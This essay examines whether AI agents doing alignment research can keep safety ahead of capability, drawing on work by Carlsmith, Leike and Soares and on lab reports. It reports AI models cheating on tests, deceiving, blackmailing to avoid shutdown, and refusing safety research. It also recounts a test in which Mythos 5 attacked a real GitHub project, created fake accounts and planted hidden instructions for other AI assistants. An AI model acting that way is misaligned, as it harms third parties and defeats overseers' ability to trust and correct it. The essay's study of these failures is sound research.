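# Can automated alignment research close the gap between required and achievable alignment standards?

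## What the gap is, and why AI is expected to do the research

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it intend. It concerns the system's aims, not its skill or morals. An aligned system can try to carry out a request and fail because it lacks the ability, and a system that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer counts as aligned with the scammer, as the news site Transformer noted in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026).

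In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when a situation is unlike those in its training. Arguments about future systems are mostly about value alignment. Developers now train for it largely by rewarding behaviour that matches a written specification, and Pachocki acknowledges that the result can be brittle because it depends on the system generalising well from the cases covered in training. The failure that worries researchers most is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim.

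The developers of the most capable AI systems plan to have AI agents do much of the research on this problem. An agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. The developers worry that AI development will outpace human alignment research, because AI systems already help to build their successors and human alignment researchers are few. Transformer estimates that roughly 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025.

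### Required and achievable standards

The **required standard** is the level of justified confidence in a system's alignment that people need before they can use it safely. It rises with the system's capability and with the stakes of its use. A chatbot that suggests recipes can be a little unreliable without much harm, but people need far stronger evidence before putting the same model in charge of a bank's payments or of the training run that produces its successor. The **achievable standard** is the level of confidence that the methods and evidence available at a given time can deliver. The **gap** is the distance between the two.

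A made-up example shows how wide the gap can get. Suppose a system takes a million high-stakes actions a year, and people will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe in any year. If each action independently has probability p of going catastrophically wrong, the chance of a year without catastrophe is (1 − p)^1,000,000. For that to be at least 0.99, p can be at most about 0.01 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million.

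Suppose testers try to establish this by running N independent trials, and they see no failures. A system with failure rate p would produce that record with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 0.05 when N is about 3/p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So N trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/N. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 million requires 300 million such trials, which is three hundred years of the system's own work. If the testers see one failure, the number rises to about 474 million. Running 10,000 trials without a failure would rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, and a system with that rate would cause 300 catastrophes a year.

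Both assumptions behind the calculation make the test look more informative than it is. The first is that the trials are independent, but a thousand rewordings of the same scenario are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The second is that the trials come from conditions like those of use, which is impossible for the cases that matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal signals, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the real system. A capable system may also notice that it is being tested, and testers can't assume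 that this will make it behave better. Google DeepMind's safety team has seen Gemini behave worse, apparently because the model took the exercise for a test of strategic skill (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*).

Clean trials are only one kind of evidence, though, and there are ways to need fewer of them. If a separate monitor stopped 99 of every 100 catastrophic actions, the system itself could fail once in a million actions, and 3 million clean trials would be enough. The monitor wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed if the system failed only in the cases the monitor misses, which a scheming system would try to arrange. Understanding how a system works can also reduce the need for trials. Engineers can put people on a rocket without first flying it 300 million times because they know enough about materials and loads to trust their conclusions in cases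 they have never tried. Nobody yet understands AI systems that well. Pachocki writes that the field lacks a satisfactory theory of how these systems generalise and is unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

The developers describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic has said that its alignment measurements mainly cover fairly surface-level properties, which are enough to vouch for a chatbot, but that it expects future systems to work in more varied and sometimes high-stakes settings. In a 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that, ideally, a developer whose alignment process appears to succeed should be able to conclude that the model really is aligned. It considered the field unlikely to reach this ideal to an adequate degree in time, and even less likely to know that it had.

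The gap may be narrow for today's models, mostly because the required standard is still low. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed that the danger from the company's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet. The required standard will rise as models become more capable, with no guarantee that the achievable standard will keep up.

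### The capability frontier and the safety range

In a series of essays in 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, described this race with a simple model that places AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's **capability frontier** is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its **safety range** extends up to the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range all the way up to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the terms above, the frontier is inside the range as long as the achievable standard is at least as high as the standard the developer's most powerful system requires. Carlsmith notes that the model works for any safety standard, such as a given probability of failure, so it applies to the 1% in the example as well as to a stricter figure.

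Three things can keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress is the ability to make more powerful systems safe, risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step is, and capability restraint is deliberately slowing or stopping the growth of AI capability. He illustrates them with an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint).

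A reader who commented on *AI for AI safety*, a later essay in the series, found the notion of a safety range dubious because an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. That seems right. In the example above, adding a monitor changed the evidence the system needed by a factor of a hundred without changing the system. The range therefore depends on a system's setting and safeguards as well as its capability. Carlsmith himself calls the model a toy and lists what it leaves out, including differences in how severe a failure would be and the presence of several developers in the race, each with its own frontier and range. One developer's caution does little to restrain the others. The model's main claim still holds despite these objections because it is only that risk tends to grow as the frontier advances, and that the ability to make systems safe has to grow too.

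### Two feedback loops

The argument for automating alignment research starts from the possibility that AI will itself advance the capability frontier. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the AI capability feedback loop, AI systems do AI research that produces more capable systems, which then do the next round of research better and faster. In the AI safety feedback loop, developers apply AI labour they can already use safely to safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. The improvements let them safely use a more capable system, which then does more of the same work. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop will either outpace the capability loop, by extending the safety range faster than the frontier advances, or restrain it, by giving people the means to hold back when they need to.

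The capability loop has visibly started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI, too, expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than such numbers suggest.

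It is less clear that the safety loop will run as fast. Capability researchers can usually measure what they are after. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers lack such a signal because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, the event they care about is a misaligned act in real use, and they can't wait for it to happen.

If the capability loop runs on fast, plentiful AI labour while alignment research depends on slower, scarcer human researchers, the frontier will leave the safety range unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers show great restraint. Carlsmith's case for automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* rests on this point. He doubts that anyone will manage a long pause, so he looks for a way to use AI labour for alignment research too.

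### Kinds of alignment work

Some jobs in alignment research would be much easier for an AI system to take over than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published in November by the research group Forethought, sorts them into three types.

Empirical alignment research is designing and running experiments, given some notion of what the researchers are aiming for. For example, researchers might test which training methods raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Researchers can assess it mainly by argument, since often no experiment or proof can settle the question. Direct alignment work is making a particular system more aligned, for instance by searching its training data for examples that teach bad habits or by supervising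 the system while it trains. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

Cotton-Barratt classes the design of benchmarks as conceptual research. This is surprising because, in current practice, the person who runs an alignment experiment has often had to devise the measure too, and that is often the hardest part. An AI system can learn to raise a score long before anyone can trust it to choose the right measure. Companies will develop the skills for raising scores anyway, because they are nearly the same as those for automating capability research. If this is right, cheap empirical labour will arrive first, and its value will depend on how good the available measures are.

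Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion from an experiment in which AI agents worked on the problem of using a weak model to teach a stronger one. A method's score, the performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between the weak teacher's result and the result of full supervision that the method closes. The task is **outcome-gradable**, meaning that a score fixed in advance can measure success. The researchers concluded that automated research on such problems is already practical, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

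Fuzzy tasks, as Bowkis and colleagues call them, are at the other end. They lack clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Fuzziness needn't be a problem. Most people can't specify exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but they reliably recognise one and can correct a machine that gets it wrong. Problems arise with **hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks**, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one may well be such a task.

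A single one of Cotton-Barratt's categories can include both gradable and fuzzy work. One can count the successes of an automated search for inputs that make a model misbehave, but someone has to decide which misbehaviour to look for, how realistic to make the setting and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues stress that such small decisions feed into larger ones about whether the experiment is valid. An AI system that takes over the empirical work also takes over many of these decisions.

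### Where the plan came from

The proposal to build an AI system for this purpose goes back to March 2022, when Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, made it in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He suggested that people might not be able to solve the whole alignment problem themselves and didn't need to try. They could instead aim for a "minimal viable product", a system aligned well enough to speed up the research that aligns more capable ones. He called this an alignment MVP, a term Carlsmith has since used for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike also named the main drawback, that a system able to do this work is probably close to one that speeds up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment.

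OpenAI adopted the idea as company strategy in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, pledged computing power, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at scale with large amounts of compute. To align that researcher, the team would develop ways of training on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help with the evaluation. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and would train some models to be misaligned on purpose to check that its methods caught them.

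In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan from the same month, Leike said he wanted a much higher degree of confidence for superintelligence than a set of empirical tests could give. He mentioned formal verification as a possibility, but didn't think anyone knew what the answer would look like. His human-level researcher would first work out how to align a better version of itself, which would take the next step, and so on, instead of starting with superintelligence.

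The Superalignment team did not last, and Leike moved to Anthropic, but the plan to automate alignment research continued. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system could also do alignment research. In the same document, OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace. Anthropic's position is similar. In August 2026 it called automating alignment research increasingly important if safety research is to keep up with AI that helps to build itself. Two months earlier, it had said that what would happen to alignment under full self-improvement was something it was "least certain about".

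When Google DeepMind set out its approach in 2025, it described automated alignment research as a supporting tool and not the central goal. The Decoder reported that the company itself drew the contrast with OpenAI. The difference may have narrowed since. Shah and Farquhar say that the safety team now works on aligning current Gemini models partly because near-future versions might drive AI research directly, and those would then be the models that most need to be aligned.

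Bowkis and colleagues reduce the various plans to a common outline. Agent 0, which people have by some means concluded is not scheming, helps them do research on Agent 1. That research produces an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, and it joins the work on Agent 2. The hope is that each increase in capability is small enough that the previous agent can do the research it requires. Human researchers hand over more of the work at every stage.

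### Three views of whether it will work

People who expect automated research to keep pace with capability think this chain can hold. Leike is among the more hopeful, because he thinks building a trustworthy AI researcher as good as a human one is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" but lists many ways to fail. Their case depends on how much faster research goes when labour is cheap but computing power is not, and on whether developers can trust the AI researchers not to cheat or hold back good work.

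Others think alignment research is limited by a lack of ideas. They expect AI labour to stay unhelpful, unsafe or both until humans make radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith attributes the strongest version of this view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. As he understands them, these leaders believe that even today's human researchers will not manage it, and that the world should halt frontier development for long enough to enhance human intelligence first. Someone can share the underlying doubt without going that far. If the missing part is conceptual, many agents raising scores on existing benchmarks will leave the gap about where it was, and they may produce a lot of reassuring evidence in the process.

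The remaining view is that AI systems could do the research, but companies probably won't let them do enough of it. An alignment MVP may be of little use if it arrives only a few months before dangerous systems or gets only a small share of the computing power. Anthropic says it would probably slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that nobody has yet built a way to verify this. Pachocki, who directs research at one of these companies, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

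## The case that automated research can keep pace

People who expect automated research to keep pace with capability usually concede that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely hard, but they deny that humans have to do it themselves. Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) sets the smaller target of building a model that is as good as its makers at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it with that research more than they trust themselves. Leike argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too.

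He thinks the smaller target is much easier to hit because alignment researchers can check work in their own field. As he explained in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, developers align chat models largely by showing people pairs of answers and training on their preferences, which works only while people can tell which answer is better. A system much smarter than its judges could hide flaws from them, and they couldn't tell a system that only pretended to help from one that was really trying to. People could still understand and judge the work of a human-level automated researcher.

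### From one agent to the next

In the bootstrapping chain, agent N helps align agent N+1 by writing training data, searching for misbehaviour, reading transcripts and proposing fixes. N+1 then does the same for its successor. No agent has to align something far more capable than itself, and nobody needs a method that works on superintelligence until agents just short of it are available to look for one.

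The chain has to start with a trustworthy agent. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If the first capable automated researchers arrive soon, he expects them to be fairly similar to those models, and so plausibly not schemers either.

Every link also needs training methods, which make the new agent more aligned, and validation methods, which developers use to judge how confident to be that the training worked. Leike told 80,000 Hours that developers must keep the two separate. If they train on their validation tests, the agent can learn to pass the tests without becoming aligned, and good results become weak evidence of alignment.

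The plan depends on each step being small. Methods that worked on agent N will probably work on N+1 if the two are similar, and agent N will be able to follow most of what N+1 does. A small step also limits the damage from a mistake, since a misaligned agent barely stronger than its predecessor will have trouble getting past safeguards that contained that predecessor.

Taking smaller steps toward superintelligence reduces risk only up to a point, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose superintelligence is 10 units away from today's models, and a step of size s goes irrecoverably wrong with probability 0.001 × s². A single 10-unit step fails with probability 10%, while ten one-unit steps have a combined failure probability of about 1%. Even smaller steps would lower the total further, because the risk of a step shrinks faster than its size. But any decision to release a model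 can also go wrong through haste or confusion, so suppose every step carries an additional fixed risk of 0.2%. Ten steps then carry a total risk of about 3%, and a hundred steps of 0.1 units carry about 18%, which is worse than the single step. Past some point, the quality of each release decision matters more than the size of the step.

The sum also treats each step's failure as independent of the others. A reader who replied to Leike's post doubted that this would hold for a chain of AI researchers. Separate groups of human scientists make different mistakes and correct one another. A chain of closely related models has no outside group to do this, so agent N+1 may share agent N's blind spots and pass them on. The reader added that research involves judgement calls throughout, from what to plot to which pattern to flag, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Leike suggests having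 models replicate their most interesting results many times. This would catch random errors, but copies of one model can repeat a shared error every time.

Some researchers have become more hopeful partly because progress so far has looked fairly smooth, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no new model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a lot of capital and improve relatively slowly during training. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment.

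Even smooth growth in capability can lead to abrupt changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble to be particularly likely when systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then take many more actions, including hiding what they do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that much of the current toolkit starts to break down once models are very superhuman. Leike agrees that this is the hard part, and compares it to raising the score on a test that one can't see and doesn't fully trust.

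Carlsmith replies that researchers can study the new problems in the new systems, provided those systems can't take over straight away. He grants that nobody can safely give a system a real chance of seizing power to see what it does, but points out that people often predict behaviour in untried situations. Someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before ever handing him a knife, that he won't stab them. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have a lifetime's experience of how human character carries over from one situation to another, and the field lacks that knowledge about AI systems.

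### Why the indirect route should be no harder

Carlsmith makes the argument for the indirect route explicit. He compares a humans-only path, on which people work out for themselves how to build an aligned superintelligence, with a path on which they first build an alignment MVP, a system that can safely do alignment research at the level of top experts. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an MVP, and weaker systems could be too, so anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence can build an MVP. If people could finish the job unaided, they could also finish it with help from MVPs, which do the same research at least as well and faster. The MVP path is therefore open whenever the humans-only path is, and it may be open even when the humans-only path is not.

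The claim that an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence is close to true by definition, so it doesn't establish much. The two would be equally hard if nearly all the difficulty lay in giving any capable system the right aims. Carlsmith is sceptical of this because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own. He is probably right, since a human-level researcher can work in a sandbox, under monitoring, on tasks that people have chosen, and a superintelligence would be much harder to confine.

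Developers also need to know whether they have built an MVP. An MVP does its research safely by definition, but a system that seems to qualify may be producing work with faults that its users can't see. It must also meet a higher standard than its own capability would suggest, because its mistakes affect the judgement about whether a more powerful successor is safe. People can reduce this risk by staying involved. Carlsmith distinguishes the MVP from what he calls hand-off, the point where humans no longer play a meaningful part in the quality or safety of the research. Before hand-off, the research could run at full speed while people review it as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, provided they find it before it is too late.

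The claim that humans with MVPs can do whatever humans can do alone assumes that both have the same amount of time. Carlsmith notes that an MVP that is merely as good as top experts offers only speed. Capability researchers would get much the same speed from the same models, so MVPs may shorten the time left for using them. Humans alone might have had thirty years, while humans with MVPs might have only two but do far more work in each. Whether that is better depends on how much extra labour helps when computing power is scarce. Carlsmith adds that building a helper first isn't always efficient, for example when the task is folding the laundry. It makes sense when a task is hard to do alone, the helper would help a lot, and making the helper is clearly easier than doing the task. He thinks alignment plausibly meets all three conditions.

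Somebody will probably have an AI that can do the research before humans lose control, though perhaps only shortly before. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. The remaining difficulty would be getting that research from it safely.

Both paths could fail. Humans may not be clever enough to build an MVP, even with help from weaker AI. Or they may build one and find that no amount of research at the level of top human experts is enough, even when it goes into designing stronger helpers. Leike's argument allows for this, since he claims only that an automated researcher can align superintelligence if humans can. Carlsmith sees two options in that case. People could refrain from building superintelligence, or they could enhance human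 researchers, for example by emulating whole human brains in software, in the hope that enhanced people would keep human values by default. He notes that anyone who thinks MVPs would fail has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

Carlsmith thinks automated research would still be useful in that world because it could produce evidence that the problem is this hard, which might persuade people to stop. For that to work, the agents would have to recognise that their research was failing and report it. Shared blind spots could both cause the failure and hide it.

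### The evidence from 2025

Leike's optimism rests more on what happened to Anthropic's models in 2025 than on this argument. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Researchers had long worried that this would produce agents that pick up unwanted goals and learn to deceive, and some early results fit that worry. Claude Sonnet 3.7 habitually cheated on coding tests. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. Most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, though Anthropic dealt with most of that before release. Leike was nervous enough about the trend to write an internal memo, which he says didn't age well.

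He relies mainly on automated audits, which he calls the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was a lot more aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too, and GPT-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5.

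Much of the gain came from simple fixes. Anthropic addressed agentic misalignment, the failure behind the blackmail, by adding some example data, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for training the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of agentic misalignment was essentially zero. Leike admits in a footnote that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude with the same abilities. If a little data can move behaviour that far in either direction, the good behaviour may not extend far beyond the situations the data covers.

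Over the same year, Claude took over much of the research. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand, and by the end of the year Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard training and evaluation jobs mostly by itself, carried out audits and did most of the transcript reading. Models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. Leike says deciding which ideas to pursue takes only a small fraction of the team's time, so automating everything else would be a large gain even if people kept making those decisions. He concedes that the team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

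In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to the number of staff, their answers imply that the tools made each person about 11–33% more productive. That is a useful gain, but far from enough to replace the researchers.

Outside testers also found a problem that the audit scores didn't reveal. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research at all. Both belong to the generation whose audit scores had improved so much. A model that refuses to do alignment research is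 of little use for automating it, however well the model behaves otherwise.

Another weakness of the audits is that they are partly a training method in the sense Leike described in 2023. He says they have been useful for guiding his team's fixes. Even if nobody trains on the transcripts, a team that keeps whichever changes raise the audit score may keep some that only hide a problem from the auditor.

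Models may also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Leike's team looked for this suspicion in the models' internal signals. The team found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more suspicious and removed that data. The resulting model was less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike concludes that suspicion explains only a small part of the improvement, at least in Anthropic's models. This is fairly good evidence, because if suspicion had been producing the good behaviour, reducing it should have made the model behave worse.

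### Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what a model can do. After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. It submitted a malicious change to the code, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment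 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's progress from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to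 attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often made bad excuses in its reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers who use such assistants also keep these files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, this limits what the 2025 audits can show, because a model can behave well in the situations auditors stage and still misbehave many hours into a hard task.

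Mythos 5 was not the only model with this fault. Six of the seven models in the replay, including Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, often attacked in situations where they also said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between words and actions. Mythos 5 stood out more in Anthropic's own replay, which started from one particular point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

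Behaviour this bad, or at least the opportunity for it, seems to be rare. After four earlier incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the open internet, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but AISI's researchers think Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in those incidents because the model's excuses would have made the conduct look acceptable.

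Results for Anthropic's later models are mixed. Mythos 5.1 was among the six models that often attacked in the replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the seventh, Opus 5.5.

The result for Opus 5.5 fits one part of Leike's case, that developers can often reduce a fault quickly once they can see and measure it. Garriga-Alonso's claim that developers can fail and learn from the failure also held this time, though partly because the attack failed.

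The regression also weakens the hope that one model's good record is evidence that the next will behave well. The 2025 audits and the replays of the 2026 incident measure different things, so their results don't form a single trend, but extrapolating the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 would not have predicted Mythos 5's behaviour. There had been an earlier sign that Anthropic's Mythos models differed from their predecessors. In UK AISI's tests, when Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way, it reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its gains on capability benchmarks look modest.

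The bootstrapping chain also requires people to find out that an agent is unsafe before it starts work on its successor. Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project in an outside institute's test, after Anthropic had already given selected partners access to the model. If Mythos 5 had been aligning the next model during those months, its tendency to find bad reasons for carrying on with its current approach would have affected that research too. Repairing Mythos 5 later would not have corrected the conclusions it had already reached.

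The improvement in Opus 5.5 is also less certain than those in 2025. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may come partly from the model suspecting that it is in an alignment test. Such suspicion generally led models not to attack, and it was more common in Anthropic's more recent models. Suspicion and misconduct both fell in Opus 4.5, but in Opus 5.5 misconduct fell while suspicion rose, so some unknown part of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests. Anthropic could find out how much by removing whatever teaches the model to suspect a test and then measuring again, as it did with Opus 4.5.

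## The case that new ideas, not labour, are what is missing

Anthropic could repair its models in 2025 because its researchers could see the faults and test for them. Some researchers believe aligning a superintelligence is a different kind of problem, because nobody yet has the concepts needed to describe a solution.

### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued before AI systems could do much research that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of skilled people doesn't cut the time to finish the job to about a quarter. He saw each newcomer with the drive to lead a research programme start a new one. He found no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human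 preferences, and later arrivals sped up neither. He thought good support staff might double a leader's pace, but he had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to work on one approach, and had failed. He didn't think anyone was doing anything wrong, because the space of possible approaches is huge, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and any two who do will probably choose different approaches.

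In his simplest model, every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so adding approaches saves no time. He grants that real approaches differ in length, so extra leaders can help. Suppose each approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one leader will need 30 years, the fastest of four will need 24, and the fastest of a thousand just over 20. The first few extra leaders save years, but later ones save almost nothing because even the shortest possible approach takes 20 years.

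Soares's explanation is about people and may not apply to AI. Copies of one model presumably share most of their intuitions, so a thousand of them could work on a single programme more easily than a thousand strong-minded scientists. But they would have fewer distinct approaches to try, which could make the field less likely to find the right idea. Working on a single programme also helps only if the work can be divided.

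### Work that has to happen in order

Soares doubts that the most important work can be divided. In another toy model, he supposes that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, but 40,000 people would be no faster. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal in this model, even if it also completes all the divisible work.

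Long pieces arise when each step depends on the one before. Here is a made-up chain that might lead to an aligned system:

1. Work out what it means for a neural network to have an aim.
2. Find something measurable inside the network that reveals its aims.
3. Learn how aims change as a network becomes more capable.
4. Design training that instils the intended aim and keeps it in place.
5. Decide what evidence would show that the training had worked.

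If each step takes six months, the chain takes two and a half years. A thousand agents can't make progress by starting with the third step, because they don't yet know what an aim is or how to detect one. They could run thousands of experiments on something else and call it an aim, which would look like progress.

Guessing ahead can shorten the chain. Suppose each step has ten plausible answers, and working through a step reveals which is right. One team starts on the first step, ten more start on the second, each assuming a different answer to the first, and a hundred start on the third. These 111 teams complete three steps in six months, and 11 teams can complete the remaining two in the next six months, so the chain takes one year. Completing all five steps at once would take 11,111 teams, since each further step multiplies the number by about ten. A thousand workers would therefore speed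 up the work, but by far less than a thousandfold. Guessing ahead also requires a list of plausible answers that includes the right one, and people who think ideas are the bottleneck deny that anyone has such a list.

Soares argues from history that some of the work is like this. He thinks it is hard to get something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without one person spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts but young enough to look elsewhere, replaces them. A reader who agreed with him estimated that a new field usually takes 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of any group that had shortened that time.

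This history is good evidence that conceptual work happens in sequence, but weaker evidence about how long each step has to take. The length of human careers set much of the old pace. A scientist needs two decades to train and may spend four more defending their early views, whereas developers train new models every few months. A model that thinks ten times as fast as a person could also finish a chain of pure thought in a tenth of the time. Still, a new model isn't quite a new generation in Soares's sense, because it learns from much the same writing as its predecessor, with the same bad concepts in it.

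Soares thinks many people can share some alignment research, and his clearest example is studying the behaviour of existing systems. His clearest example of work that has to be done sequentially is developing a theory of minds. By his account, automated researchers would speed up a lot of what the field now does, but not the part that determines when the field finishes.

### Hidden assumptions in ordinary experiments

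A reader who commented on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that experiments need concepts too, which would make it hard to have AI agents run the experiments while people supply the concepts. The commenter had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another, and found figures of about 10 milliseconds and about 1 millisecond. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers. They might then try other methods, find that most gave 10 milliseconds, and conclude that biology is messy and results depend on the method.

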